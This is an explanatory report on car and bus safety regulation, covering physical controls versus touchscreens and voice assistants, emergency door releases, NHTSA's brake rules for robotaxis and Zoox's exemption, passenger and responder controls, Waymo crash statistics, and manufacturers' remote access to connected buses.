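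Another draft, a vehicle lighting standard published on 20 October, would ban switching lamps off by voice and any control of them by gesture, according to 刘 (2026), in *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标！L3级及以上自动驾驶拟启用蓝绿色标志灯*, a report in the National Business Daily. Comments are open until 19 December 2026, and the proposed start date is 1 January 2028.

The lighting draft bans voice assistants only from turning headlights off, which is the dangerous mistake. A driver could still ask for the headlights to come on, and turning on an unwanted lamp would usually be just a nuisance. The ban is also easy to test because it doesn't depend on how well the assistant understands speech. It would have prevented the Z20's first fault, and a physical light control would have helped with the second.

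### Euro NCAP's new criteria

Euro NCAP tests new cars in Europe and awards them up to five stars for safety. Since January 2026, its ratings have considered "the placement, clarity, and ease of use of essential controls", including whether common functions have physical buttons, according to GoAuto (2026). Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but a car loses points if it offers only touch controls for safety-critical functions, heise reports. *车企集体回归实体按键，中欧监管新规成硬性门槛*, from the Chinese car blog 热点解码局 (2026), lists five such functions: turn signals, wipers, hazard lights, the horn and the emergency call. The Australasian programme, ANCAP, made a similar change this year.

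The European list is much shorter than China's 19 functions, and a carmaker may ignore it and accept a worse rating. But a rating system can score a well-placed control above a badly placed one, which a legal minimum does not do.

### What looking at a screen costs the driver

A driver can reach for the wiper stalk, recognise it by its shape and feel it click. Controls on a flat screen can't be found by touch, so the driver has to look. If the function is in a submenu, the driver may have to look once to open the menu, again to find the function and again to see whether the car has responded.

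During a two-second glance away from the road, a car travels 28 metres at 50 km/h and 67 metres at 120 km/h. Over three 1.5-second glances at 120 km/h, it travels 150 metres in total, though the driver can check the road in between. A button would reduce the distance driven without watching the road only if the driver could find it without looking, which takes some familiarity with the car.

This arithmetic shows how far a car moves but doesn't measure how long real drivers look away. Chinese reports often quote exact timings for using buttons and screens. Internet Info Agency, for example, credits some to Euro NCAP and others to NHTSA but names no study, so readers can't check the tasks, the cars or the number of drivers.

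Tests by ADAC, the German motoring association, give some indirect evidence. ADAC grades how easy cars are to operate, and lower grades are better. The average worsened from 2.3 in 2019 to 2.6 in 2022 and 2.7 in 2025, when some cars scored 4.0, heise reports. Carmakers were moving more functions to screens during those years. But the grade covers ease of operation as a whole, and the cars changed in other ways too, so it's unclear how much of the decline came from touchscreens.

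### Doors that would not open after a crash

A driver who can't find the right menu may still have time to try again. Someone inside a burning car may not.

In a conventional car, pulling the door handle moves a rod or cable that opens the latch. On an electrically operated door, the handle is a switch that signals a computer, and a motor opens the latch. If a collision knocks out the low-voltage supply, pulling the handle does nothing. A separate mechanical release that works without electricity is a better solution than a latch that springs open whenever the power fails, because the doors might then open during the crash.

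Bloomberg linked at least 15 deaths in a dozen crashes to Tesla doors that occupants or rescuers could not open after the car lost power, according to Walford (2026), in *NHTSA*. Several of the dead had survived the collision but were then caught in a fire. Some of the people counted might have died even if the doors had opened, but these cases show why people who survive an impact still need a working exit.

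A mechanical release is little help if people can't find it. In August 2026 China's market regulator published recalls by Chery, Geely, XPeng, Leapmotor, Tesla and Xiaomi over their emergency door releases. Problems included releases so close in colour to the interior trim that people had trouble spotting them, according to Global Times. Ars Technica's *Chinese regulators tell Tesla to fix nearly 3 million cars* (2026) reports that Tesla has to add labels for the rear doors to 2.98 million Model 3 and Model Y cars in China. Labels are quick to fit to cars already on the road, but they help less in smoke or darkness, or when the passenger is a child who can't read.

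China has gone further for new cars with GB 48001-2026, a mandatory standard that regulators approved in January 2026 and that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Every door except the tailgate must have a mechanical release both inside and outside. The outside release is for rescuers, who can't reach the inside one when the car is locked and the occupants are unconscious. The October draft would also ban fully hidden handles and require enough room for a hand, Gasgoo reports.

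The United States is moving more slowly. In November 2025 a member of the public asked NHTSA to investigate the emergency release on the 2022 Tesla Model 3, arguing that it was hard to find and poorly marked. Walford writes that NHTSA refused. It had found only one matching complaint, and the federal door standard, FMVSS 206, has no rules on where a manual release should be or how to label it. NHTSA instead plans a new standard requiring a "robust and obvious door egress system" in all new vehicles.

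An industry-wide standard makes sense, since Tesla is not the only maker with such doors. But it would not change the cars people already own, and Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety expects no compliance deadline before 2030. Representative Robin Kelly has introduced a bill that would require manual releases and access for rescuers. Some makers are acting sooner. Tesla's chief designer said in 2025 that the company was reworking its handles, and Rivian is moving the manual release on its R2 SUV closer to the powered handle. Rivian's change should help because a frightened passenger will probably reach first for the handle they use every day.

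### The case for screens and voice control

Carmakers prefer screens because one screen is easier to stock than many different buttons, allows a cleaner design and can receive new functions through updates, Electrek explains. Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, also said in March 2026 that touch controls cost about half as much to make as physical ones, according to the Chinese news site 杭州网's *因为找触控按键发生的车祸，不会再发生了* (2026). Brands such as BYD, Xiaomi and Tesla argue that software can replace switches and make driving simpler, newmobility.news reports. Chinese officials reply that carmakers have put fashion ahead of safety.

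The argument for screens is convincing for maps, music and settings that drivers change while parked, because giving each of these a button would be impractical and make the dashboard hard to use. The argument is much weaker for wipers or hazard lights, which drivers may need within seconds. *小螺号｜汽车实体按键归来，营销噱头不能凌驾安全之上* (白, 2026), a commentary in the Beijing News, points out that an update can rearrange a layout the driver has only just learned, that touchscreens may not respond to gloved fingers, and that older drivers can struggle with nested menus.

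Voice control is arguably safer than touchscreens, because drivers can keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. It may also suit people who find small buttons hard to reach or press. But the assistant has to hear and understand the command, and the Z20 crash shows what can happen when it misunderstands and has permission to do too much. Ismail would let voice assistants control entertainment but nothing critical to driving. The Chinese lighting draft is more permissive and would still let an assistant switch lamps on. That seems the better rule for headlights, because it keeps most of the benefit of voice control but stops the assistant from switching them off, as happened in the Z20 crash.

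Another objection is that carmakers are already correcting the problem without a mandate. Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen, BYD and Xiaomi have reportedly brought back physical controls for frequently used functions, and Volkswagen has decided to make them standard on all new models from 2026, according to All About Industries. NHTSA used similar reasoning when it dropped its brake override rule after every carmaker had adopted the feature voluntarily. The Beijing News commentary counters that customers' complaints alone had little effect because carmakers that kept buttons had higher costs and looked old-fashioned. A mandatory standard removes that disadvantage because every competitor has to bear the same cost.

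Carmakers may also have brought back buttons partly because of the rules, which they had known about since February. 白 worries that some will now fit cheap, badly placed buttons just to comply. Minimum sizes and feedback requirements can rule out the worst of these, but a button that meets both can still be hidden behind the steering wheel. Euro NCAP's scoring may be more useful there, because it considers where the control is and how easily a driver can use it.

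## Robotaxis without a steering wheel or brake pedal

China's draft rules would give drivers more physical controls, while in the United States, NHTSA wants to allow cars with no driving controls if no human will ever drive them. These cars are robotaxis, which carry passengers and operate at Level 4, so nobody on board has to be ready to take over.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis that still have a steering wheel and pedals. Amazon's Zoox builds a carriage-like vehicle with two facing rows of seats and no steering wheel or brake pedal. It can reach 75 mph, according to Carrier Management (2026).

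### What the brake proposal removes and keeps

The US brake standard for cars and light trucks, FMVSS 135, dates from 1995 and assumes every vehicle has a human driver. It requires a foot pedal for the service brakes, which slow the car in ordinary driving, and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. On 26 June 2026 NHTSA proposed applying both requirements only to vehicles with manual driving controls. A robotaxi that kept its steering wheel would still need a pedal, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

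The proposal does not change how well a car must stop. A car with cold brakes must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, according to Automotive Testing Technology International's *How NHTSA’s FMVSS 135 proposal redefines brake validation* (2026). With hot brakes, at least one of two stops must take no more than 89 metres. The parking brake must still hold the car on a 20% slope for five minutes and stay engaged by mechanical means alone, so that a power failure can't release it.

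The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat. NHTSA tentatively reasons that passengers need this information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. A passenger who sees the light before setting off can get out, but if it comes on at 60 km/h, the passenger can only request a stop.

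Stopping distance is currently measured from the moment the driver's foot applies force to the brake pedal. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that in a car without a pedal, it would be measured from the moment the driving software sends the electronic command to brake. An actuator turns that command into physical force, so a slow actuator would increase the measured distance. At 100 km/h, a delay of a tenth of a second adds almost three metres.

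The time the software needs to notice an obstacle doesn't count, just as a human driver's reaction time doesn't count in the pedal test. If the software took a second longer to recognise a pedestrian, the car would travel another 28 metres at that speed and still pass. NHTSA acknowledges that the proposal does not cover whether the car brakes appropriately in a given situation, and leaves that to a future standard for automated driving.

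The test also needs new definitions. Engineers now press the pedal with a measured force, but Automotive Testing Technology International notes that the industry has not agreed which digital signal is equivalent to a panicking driver pressing the pedal. NHTSA would let each manufacturer specify it. Another open question is whether the software may compensate for overheated brakes during the test by increasing brake pressure, as it would on the road.

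The proposal would require systems on board the car to be able to command the brakes. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, quotes it as ruling out a design in which "the braking signal can only be sent from outside the vehicle". A car built that way would lose its brakes whenever it lost its connection. The danger is realistic, because a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*. Automotive Testing Technology International describes the rule as a ban on all remote braking commands, but the wording that AAMVA quotes is narrower and appears to allow a remote command in addition to the on-board one.

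In a footnote, NHTSA writes that it is "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell such a car to stop, or how the car should respond. For now it would rely on its power to act against safety defects. AAMVA wants NHTSA to settle how the on-board brakes and any passenger stop control will work together before letting manufacturers remove the brake pedal. TTD (2026), a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and write enforceable standards for automated driving first.

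NHTSA (2026) extended the comment period by a month, to 26 August 2026. It does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December, so a manufacturer that wants to leave out the brake pedal still needs an exemption.

### The terms of Zoox's exemption

Zoox applied for an exemption in August 2025 and received it on 30 July 2026. It runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, windscreen wipers and rear visibility (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles a year. The legal basis is that full compliance would prevent Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

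Carrier Management and Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* report these conditions:

- Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, and must publish maps of where they operate.
- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times. All remote operators must be in the United States.
- The vehicles may not run in adverse weather or carry children under eight on their own.
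- Zoox must report crashes within set periods, and events such as lane departures and traffic citations every month.
- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the permission to operate. If it identifies an imminent safety risk, it can order the whole fleet to stop operating.

Zoox also needs state and local approval before it can charge for rides.

Baker Donelson calls the power to halt the fleet a "kill switch". This power exists, unlike the kill switch in the rumours about drink-driving detection, but as described, the government would use it by ordering the company to act rather than by stopping the cars directly. During the San Francisco power cut, 1,593 Waymo cars stalled on the city's streets for at least two minutes, according to Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026). An order that made every car stop where it was could cause the same kind of blockage. Letting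 the cars finish their trips or park first would avoid this, but would keep them on the road for longer with the fault that prompted the order.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that Zoox had not given detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely on public roads. The group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, said there was "no data behind the promises" (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Outsiders can't fully check this complaint, because Zoox asked for confidentiality and NHTSA published redacted versions of the application and its appendices, according to the Federal Register notice (2026). NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems exceed the performance required of a compliant vehicle, but that NHTSA still wants to make sure the automated driving works properly, which is what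 Kurdock doubted.

The conditions also depend on the exemption. NHTSA expects that once it updates its standards, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary". A manufacturer could then put cars without pedals on the road without conditions like Zoox's, unless NHTSA had adopted standards for automated driving by then. Morrison expects the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration. On the day it proposed the brake changes, NHTSA also withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have accepted reporting and disclosure duties in return for possible exemptions. Crowell reports that NHTSA expected few companies to join.

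### What a passenger can do

A robotaxi passenger can typically ask the car to pull over, call the operator's support staff, or open a door once the car has stopped.

In a Waymo, the request to pull over is a button in the phone app and on a screen in the car. It works roughly like this:

1. The passenger presses the button.
2. The driving software receives the request, much as it would receive a new destination.
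3. The software looks for a nearby place where the car can stop safely.
4. The car drives there and stops, and the passenger can get out.

An emergency stop lets a person make the car start stopping immediately, whereas a pull-over request leaves the software to decide when and where to stop. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h and the nearest free kerb is 200 metres away, hard braking would stop it in about 12 metres, but driving to the kerb would take around 15 seconds. Pulling over is fine for a passenger who feels sick, and usually better than stopping in traffic, but it is too slow if the car is about to drive into floodwater.

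The passenger's request also depends on the software driving the car, so if that software is faulty, it may not carry out the request. A brake override that shares a computer with the throttle has the same weakness.

According to AAMVA, NHTSA's proposal mentions a possible passenger control that signals the vehicle to stop. It would be separate from the main braking mechanism and would not count as part of the service or parking brakes. The brake standard would therefore do little to ensure that the control works.

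The person who answers a passenger's support call may not be able to drive the car. SAE distinguishes remote driving, in which someone steers and brakes from a distance, from remote assistance, in which someone gives the software information or advice while the software keeps driving. NHTSA used these definitions in a letter about an earlier exemption for Zoox. Support also needs a working connection and enough staff to answer.

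A mechanical door release is the only control here that can work without software, but it is dangerous to use in a moving car. It also doesn't help passengers when the danger is outside the car.

### A car that kept circling and a car that stayed put

In January 2025 Mike Johns, an AI consultant, described a Waymo ride to Phoenix airport in which the car kept circling a car park. In his video, he told a support agent that he had his seat belt on and couldn't get out. She replied that she had no option to control the car but was trying to get it to pull over, and told him to use his app. She suggested that the cause might be a routing problem. Johns counted eight circles and estimated that the problem took five to seven minutes to solve (Lake, 2025, *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*). He said he nearly missed his flight.

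Nobody appears to have been hurt, and a car circling at low speed is less dangerous than a runaway Lexus. But the ride shows how much the passenger's controls depended on other people and other software. Johns thought the problem was "between you and the car, not my phone". A button that cut power to the wheels and applied the brakes would probably have stopped the car within seconds, with little risk to other traffic in a car park.

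In January 2026 a man in San Francisco attacked a stopped Waymo with three people inside. For about six minutes he punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted death threats. Doug Fulop, one of the passengers, described the attack to the New York Times, which also saw a police report confirming his account, according to Hoodline. The car stayed still because its software makes it stop when a person is close. It drove off only after the man moved far enough away.

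The car had already stopped and Fulop and the others needed it to leave, so a stop button would not have helped them. Waymo told them that it would not remotely command the car to move while someone was standing nearby. The software also has no way for a passenger to take over from the driver's seat, even though a steering wheel and a pedal are within reach. The group stayed on the phone with support and waited.

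The attacker needed no equipment to immobilise the car, because anyone on the street can stop a Waymo immediately by standing next to it. The passengers' request to pull over does not take effect immediately. Hoodline lists similar cases from 2024, including a man who covered the sensors of an occupied robotaxi and vandals who trapped three women in their car while spray-painting it.

A "leave now" button would be harder to justify than a stop button. A frightened passenger might send the car into the attacker or a bystander, and a malicious one might do it on purpose. Waymo's rule protects people outside the car, who have not agreed to the risk. But a person can be nearby without being in the car's way. If someone is beating on a side window, the road ahead may be clear, and a human taxi driver would probably edge forward or reverse. A remote worker who can see all the camera feeds could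 be allowed to approve a slow movement away from the attacker, with the car's sensors still able to stop it.

A Waymo spokeswoman called the attack "very unfortunate" but rare. Fulop stopped using the service. Another passenger, attacked in Los Angeles by people on electric bikes, felt reassured because the cameras were recording and there was no driver to panic or make things worse.

### Should passengers have a brake?

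The main objection to a passenger brake is that somebody will use it at the wrong time. Crowell points out that a passenger could press a pedal by accident or on purpose and interfere with the automated driving. Robotaxis carry people who have been drinking or have never driven. The Toyota investigations found that experienced drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, and drivers who are supposed to be watching the road still need seconds to take over. A passenger who looks up from a phone knows less than those drivers, and may see a lorry close by and brake hard when the software was already steering safely past it.

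A sudden stop meant to prevent a crash can also cause one. At 100 km/h, a driver two seconds behind a robotaxi is 56 metres back and may not expect it to brake for no visible reason. Even if that driver reacts in time, the robotaxi is still standing in a live lane. A passenger who stops the car in a tunnel or on a level crossing may be in more danger than before.

AAMVA wants driverless cars to keep internal controls that can start the brakes, and it wants manual controls to take priority in an emergency. Robotaxis have made mistakes that a passenger could recognise without knowing how to drive. Carrier Management mentions cars that drove into construction zones and froze on flooded roads. Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles in July 2026 because they might not detect heavy smoke, which a passenger can see.

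Trains show that a passenger control need not apply the brakes directly. On many modern trains, pulling the emergency handle alerts the driver, who can delay the stop until the train is out of a tunnel. A robotaxi has no driver to make that decision, so the designer has to build it into the control. The possible designs differ mainly in how much they leave to the driving software:

| Control | What happens | If the driving software is faulty | Main drawback |
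|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-over request | The software chooses when and where to stop | May do nothing | Can be slow |
| Request with a time limit | The software chooses the place, but a separate timer forces a stop if it takes too long | Still works, after a delay | May stop the car in a bad place |
| Low-speed stop button | A separate circuit brakes the car, but only below a set speed | Still works at low speed | No help on a motorway |
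| Gentle stop at any speed | A separate controller slows the car in its lane with hazard lights on | Still works, if it doesn't need to steer | Blocks the lane |
| Brake pedal | The passenger controls the braking | Still works | Open to misuse and sudden stops |

The low-speed button seems the easiest to defend. At 15 km/h, moderate braking stops a car in about three metres, so the risk to traffic behind is small. It would have suited Johns's ride. At higher speeds, a request with a time limit keeps most of the advantage of letting the software find a safe place to stop, and covers cases where it never finds one. Both need hardware that works independently of the driving computer, protection against accidental presses, and a way to deal with people who stop cars for fun.

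As with speed assistance, much depends on whether the person or the software is more likely to be right. A passenger will seldom know better than the software in ordinary traffic, but probably does when the car is circling a car park or heading for smoke.

### How often robotaxis crash

Waymo's crash record is an important part of the case for leaving the driving to software. In September 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over about 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). By these figures, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles. The company also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo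 Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

Waymo has an interest in its own crash figures, so an outside check is valuable. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars were involved in 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places, almost the same as the company's own figure. They were involved in 68% fewer crashes overall, counting all those that a person would normally report to the police.

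The comparison was difficult because robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped underside, while private motorists leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. IIHS's researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged case by case which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported. They kept 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. Chance alone could move a count that small by roughly a quarter in either direction, which is not enough to erase the difference.

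The crash rate varied by city. It was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. An overall average therefore depends on where the cars drive most, and a good record in one city does not guarantee one in another.

The figures also cover only Waymo. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's record isn't evidence that Zoox's vehicles, which have no manual controls, are safe.

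A robotaxi fleet can have a low crash rate and still make serious mistakes. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Crash statistics leave out such events when there is no collision, as they do when a car circles a car park or stays stopped in front of an attacker with passengers inside.

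The evidence supports letting Waymo's software do the ordinary driving in the cities where IIHS found large reductions. It is much less useful for deciding whether passengers should have a stop control. That decision requires knowing how often a passenger could have prevented harm by stopping the car, and how often passengers would cause harm by stopping it needlessly. Neither the IIHS study nor Waymo's comparison measures these rates.

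### What police and firefighters can do

Emergency crews sometimes need a robotaxi to stay where it is while they treat someone beside it, and at other times they need it out of the way. With an ordinary car, they can tell the driver what to do, or get in and move it themselves.

In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other responders. TTD reports that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the agency as writing that a vehicle that can't deal safely with responders "is a danger to the general public".

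A crew usually starts by calling the operator, whose staff can guide the car or send someone. That works for one car on an ordinary day, but during the San Francisco power cut, the city's emergency department made 31 calls to Waymo's line for responders and was repeatedly put on hold, according to Hoodline. People had to move 64 of the cars themselves. A Waymo lawyer told a safety forum covered by Axios that the cars request remote guidance when they meet a dead traffic light, and that so many did so at once that the staff could not keep up. Waymo concluded that it should let the cars go ahead without an answer in such conditions, treating the junction as a four-way stop. That should reduce the blockages, but it gives the software more authority and doesn't help a fire crew that can't get through on the phone.

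Freeing a robotaxi can be slow even when staff are available. When some Zoox vehicles got stuck in an area of Las Vegas that police had blocked off, it took about ten minutes to get them out with help from remote assistants.

If a car has a steering wheel, someone can drive it away once it is in manual mode. If it has no wheel, a crew has to rely on the operator, push the car or tow it. The parking brake makes pushing harder. It must hold mechanically when the power fails, which keeps the car from rolling on a hill, but a car with no hand or foot control lacks the obvious way to release it. AAMVA objects to the brake proposal partly because responders have long used manual controls to handle vehicles in emergencies. It also wants anyone who drives such a car remotely to hold the proper licence.

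Firefighters can disable an electric vehicle by blocking its wheels and cutting its power at points marked on a rescue sheet, a diagram from the manufacturer. Zoox filed a rescue sheet, an emergency response guide and responder training material with its application. Documents like these help crews who have studied them, but crews in a city with several robotaxi companies may face a different procedure for each model. NHTSA is updating its guidance for developers, including the part on emergency responders, for the first time since 2017, but manufacturers do not have to follow it.

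A control on the outside of the car would work without a phone line, but it must not be open to everyone, because the people who trapped passengers by covering sensors or standing in the way would use it too. In many American buildings, firefighters use a key switch to take a lift out of automatic service and run it themselves. A similar switch, in the same place on every robotaxi, could release the parking brake or keep the car from moving, whichever the crew needed.

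## Remote access to cars and buses, and how owners can cut it

Robotaxis depend on a link to their operator, and many cars and buses with human drivers are permanently connected to their maker. The maker uses this connection to collect data, diagnose faults and send over-the-air updates. Owners rarely notice it and usually have no obvious way to switch it off. Transport companies worry that anyone who can change a vehicle's software remotely may also be able to stop the vehicle.

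### The ways into a connected vehicle

A connected vehicle has a modem with a SIM card or an eSIM (a chip that does the same job). The modem connects to the maker's servers over the mobile network. It also connects to the computers that run the battery, the doors and other equipment, often through a gateway that filters messages. How much an outsider can do depends largely on what the gateway lets through.

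When someone taps "unlock" in a car's phone app, the app usually sends a request to the maker's server, which checks that the account has permission and then sends a command to the car. Anyone who can log in to the account can therefore use the app from any distance. Some apps do more than unlock doors. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, cites Tesla's Summon, which lets owners control their cars remotely.

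A vehicle typically checks the digital signature on new software from an update server before installing it. The signature is a code that proves the software came from the maker. This check blocks software from strangers, but it doesn't protect the owner from the maker or from someone who has taken over the maker's systems.

| Path | Who can use it | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile connection | The maker and its suppliers | Ask the maker to deactivate it, or have a workshop disconnect the modem |
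| Phone app | Anyone with access to the account | Remove other users, change the password, or turn off app access if the car allows it |
| Update server | The maker, or a company that runs the server for it | Decline or postpone updates if the vehicle allows it |
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Devices nearby | Turn them off in the settings, if there is a setting |

Carmakers learned in 2015 that remote access was a safety risk. That July, two security researchers showed that they could interfere with a moving Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States. The mobile operator blocked the route on its network, which protected the cars without any action by their owners. The permanent repair took longer because the company couldn't send it over the mobile connection, so owners had to install new software from a USB stick or visit a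 dealer.

### Two buses in a mine

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, wanted to know what its electric buses' connections could do. In August 2025 it had two buses driven into a mine at Franzefoss in Sandvika, west of Oslo, where the rock blocked external signals. One was a new Yutong from China and the other a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. The project was called "Lion Cage", according to Bus-News.

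Changing the VDL bus's software required a physical connection, ScandAsia reports. The Yutong bus could receive updates over the air through a Romanian SIM card, and the same connection gave the maker access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that "in theory" Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable.

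The engineers found the connection and worked out what it reached. Yutong's ability to stop the bus was inferred from this, and Ruter doesn't report that anyone tried it. The press was less careful, and the report in Fortune (2025) opens by stating that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely, although it quotes Ruter's "in theory" soon afterwards. The inference is reasonable, because someone who can replace the software that manages a bus's power can probably stop the bus from starting. It is less clear whether they could also cut the power of a bus on the road, since a vehicle may accept updates only while parked.

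Yutong called remote control technically impossible. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company as saying that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle. This is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply. They may disagree partly because Ruter described what the connection can reach, while Yutong described what it uses the connection for. An owner who wants protection from misuse has to consider everything the connection can reach.

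The Yutong was also three years newer, so the test doesn't show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones. A new European bus may well accept updates over the air too.

Ruter first reported that the bus cameras were not connected to the internet. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026) now states that they do transmit images over the internet, through a system fitted later, but only to the bus operators. Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, had told its owners that nobody could steer the bus remotely because the cameras were offline. That reason no longer holds, but a remote driver would also need control of the steering, and Ruter did not report finding remote access to it.

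The experts also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies used. The platform's provider has since fixed them. Before that, even owners who trusted Yutong could have been exposed through a supplier they had never heard of.

### Taking the bus offline

The Yutong bus's systems were only loosely integrated, and a single route led from outside to its critical functions. Ruter concluded that this route would be easy to close. Ruter compared the buses' functions to those of a 2016 car, and expects later models with more driver assistance to be harder to secure.

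Taking out the SIM card may not stop remote access, despite the popular claim that it does. Land Transport Guru writes that removing the card would eliminate the risk of remote access but also disconnect other systems. Arild Tjomsland, who worked on Lion Cage, disputes the first part. He and Hanne Nettum Breivik of ITS Norway, an association for transport technology, write in *ITS Norway mener* that the tests never demonstrated removing the SIM (Breivik and Tjomsland, 2026). The project only suggested isolating the whole communications module as a possible measure. Signals may also arrive by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a hidden eSIM could replace the card. New tests were due in the autumn of 2026 to examine whether removal works.

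Ruter chose to keep the connection, but by June 2026 it had introduced mechanisms that monitor and delay signals before they reach the bus. The operator can hold back any that look suspicious while the rest of the bus keeps running.

This has two limits. A delay holds back urgent repairs as well as malicious changes, and a checkpoint can hold an update without being able to read it. Breivik and Tjomsland point out that the maker encrypts the update process and protects it as intellectual property. The operator may therefore end up deciding whether to let an update through based on when it arrived and how large it is.

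Other operators have avoided the problem by updating buses by hand. The ACT Government told its parliament in *Sovereign control of Yutong buses* (2025) that over-the-air updates had never been enabled on Canberra's current Yutong fleet, and that its own transport service installs new software. Singapore's Ministry of Transport describes a stricter routine, in which the transport authority verifies each update before authorised staff install it by cable at the depot. Makers have assured the authority that they can't send remote commands, and it plans independent tests to check this.

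Installing software by cable makes a mass attack much slower, because somebody has to visit every bus. It doesn't help if the software is malicious, so it's worth checking the software beforehand, as Singapore does.

### What Norway, Denmark and Britain did next

On 19 August 2026, Norway's transport ministry published its proposals on which buses to buy, in *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026). The ministry wants a substantial share to come from countries with which Norway cooperates on security, and wants counties to buy from several makers. The road administration estimates that without such measures, about 60% of buses will come from other countries by 2033. The transport minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, said in Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) that buses also matter for civil and military needs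 in a crisis or war.

The ministry considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would attack Chinese vehicle brands directly, but doesn't rule out digital attacks on the bus fleet. It also proposes letting buyers who can't get enough electric buses from trusted countries choose other types, despite the rule that new city buses must be emission-free. The ministry agrees with Breivik and Tjomsland that the weakness lies in modern software, whatever the fuel, so the exemption isn't based on diesel buses being safer.

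Norway has no rule yet on cutting remote access. The ministry says it knows too little to judge whether technical changes to the buses are possible or sensible, and has asked the road administration to find out. The consultation closed on 19 November. Ruter wants to buy more European buses, according to *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* (Viseth, 2026).

Denmark has more at stake in the short run. In August 2025, 420 of the 613 electric buses that Movia needed on a weekday were Chinese, according to a fact sheet in Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a briefing for Copenhagen city councillors. Yutong alone had made 262, so a fault or attack that stopped every Yutong would remove 43% of the buses needed. Movia can't require operators to replace buses during their contracts, which can run for 14 years. Buying European buses instead would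 add 2.2% to 4.5% to operators' costs.

The Danish civil protection agency told Movia that it knew of no case of anyone deactivating an electric bus remotely. It also advised Movia to consider whether one compromised component, shared by many buses, could expose the whole fleet to attack. Buying buses from several makers gives less protection if they all use the same modem or update platform.

Movia then commissioned a review from the consultancy EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. But EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus (EconoTimes, *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, 2026). Such a review can show that a maker has the right procedures on paper, but could easily miss a connection like the one Ruter found. Movia plans to ask for clearer contract terms on remote access, updates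 and incident reporting. Hemmer-Hansen writes in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (2026) that many electric buses on Danish roads can be disabled through their internet connection.

In January 2026, a member of Britain's House of Lords suggested that officials had already confirmed a flaw in Chinese-made buses. The minister, Lord Hendy, replied that the government was still looking into it, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). By May the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, was more definite in a letter to a parliamentary committee, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises. She wrote that England had just over 600 Yutong buses, about 2% of the total, and that their updates are installed in workshops, never remotely. Yutong and its British dealer had given the same assurance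 about updates in routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025).

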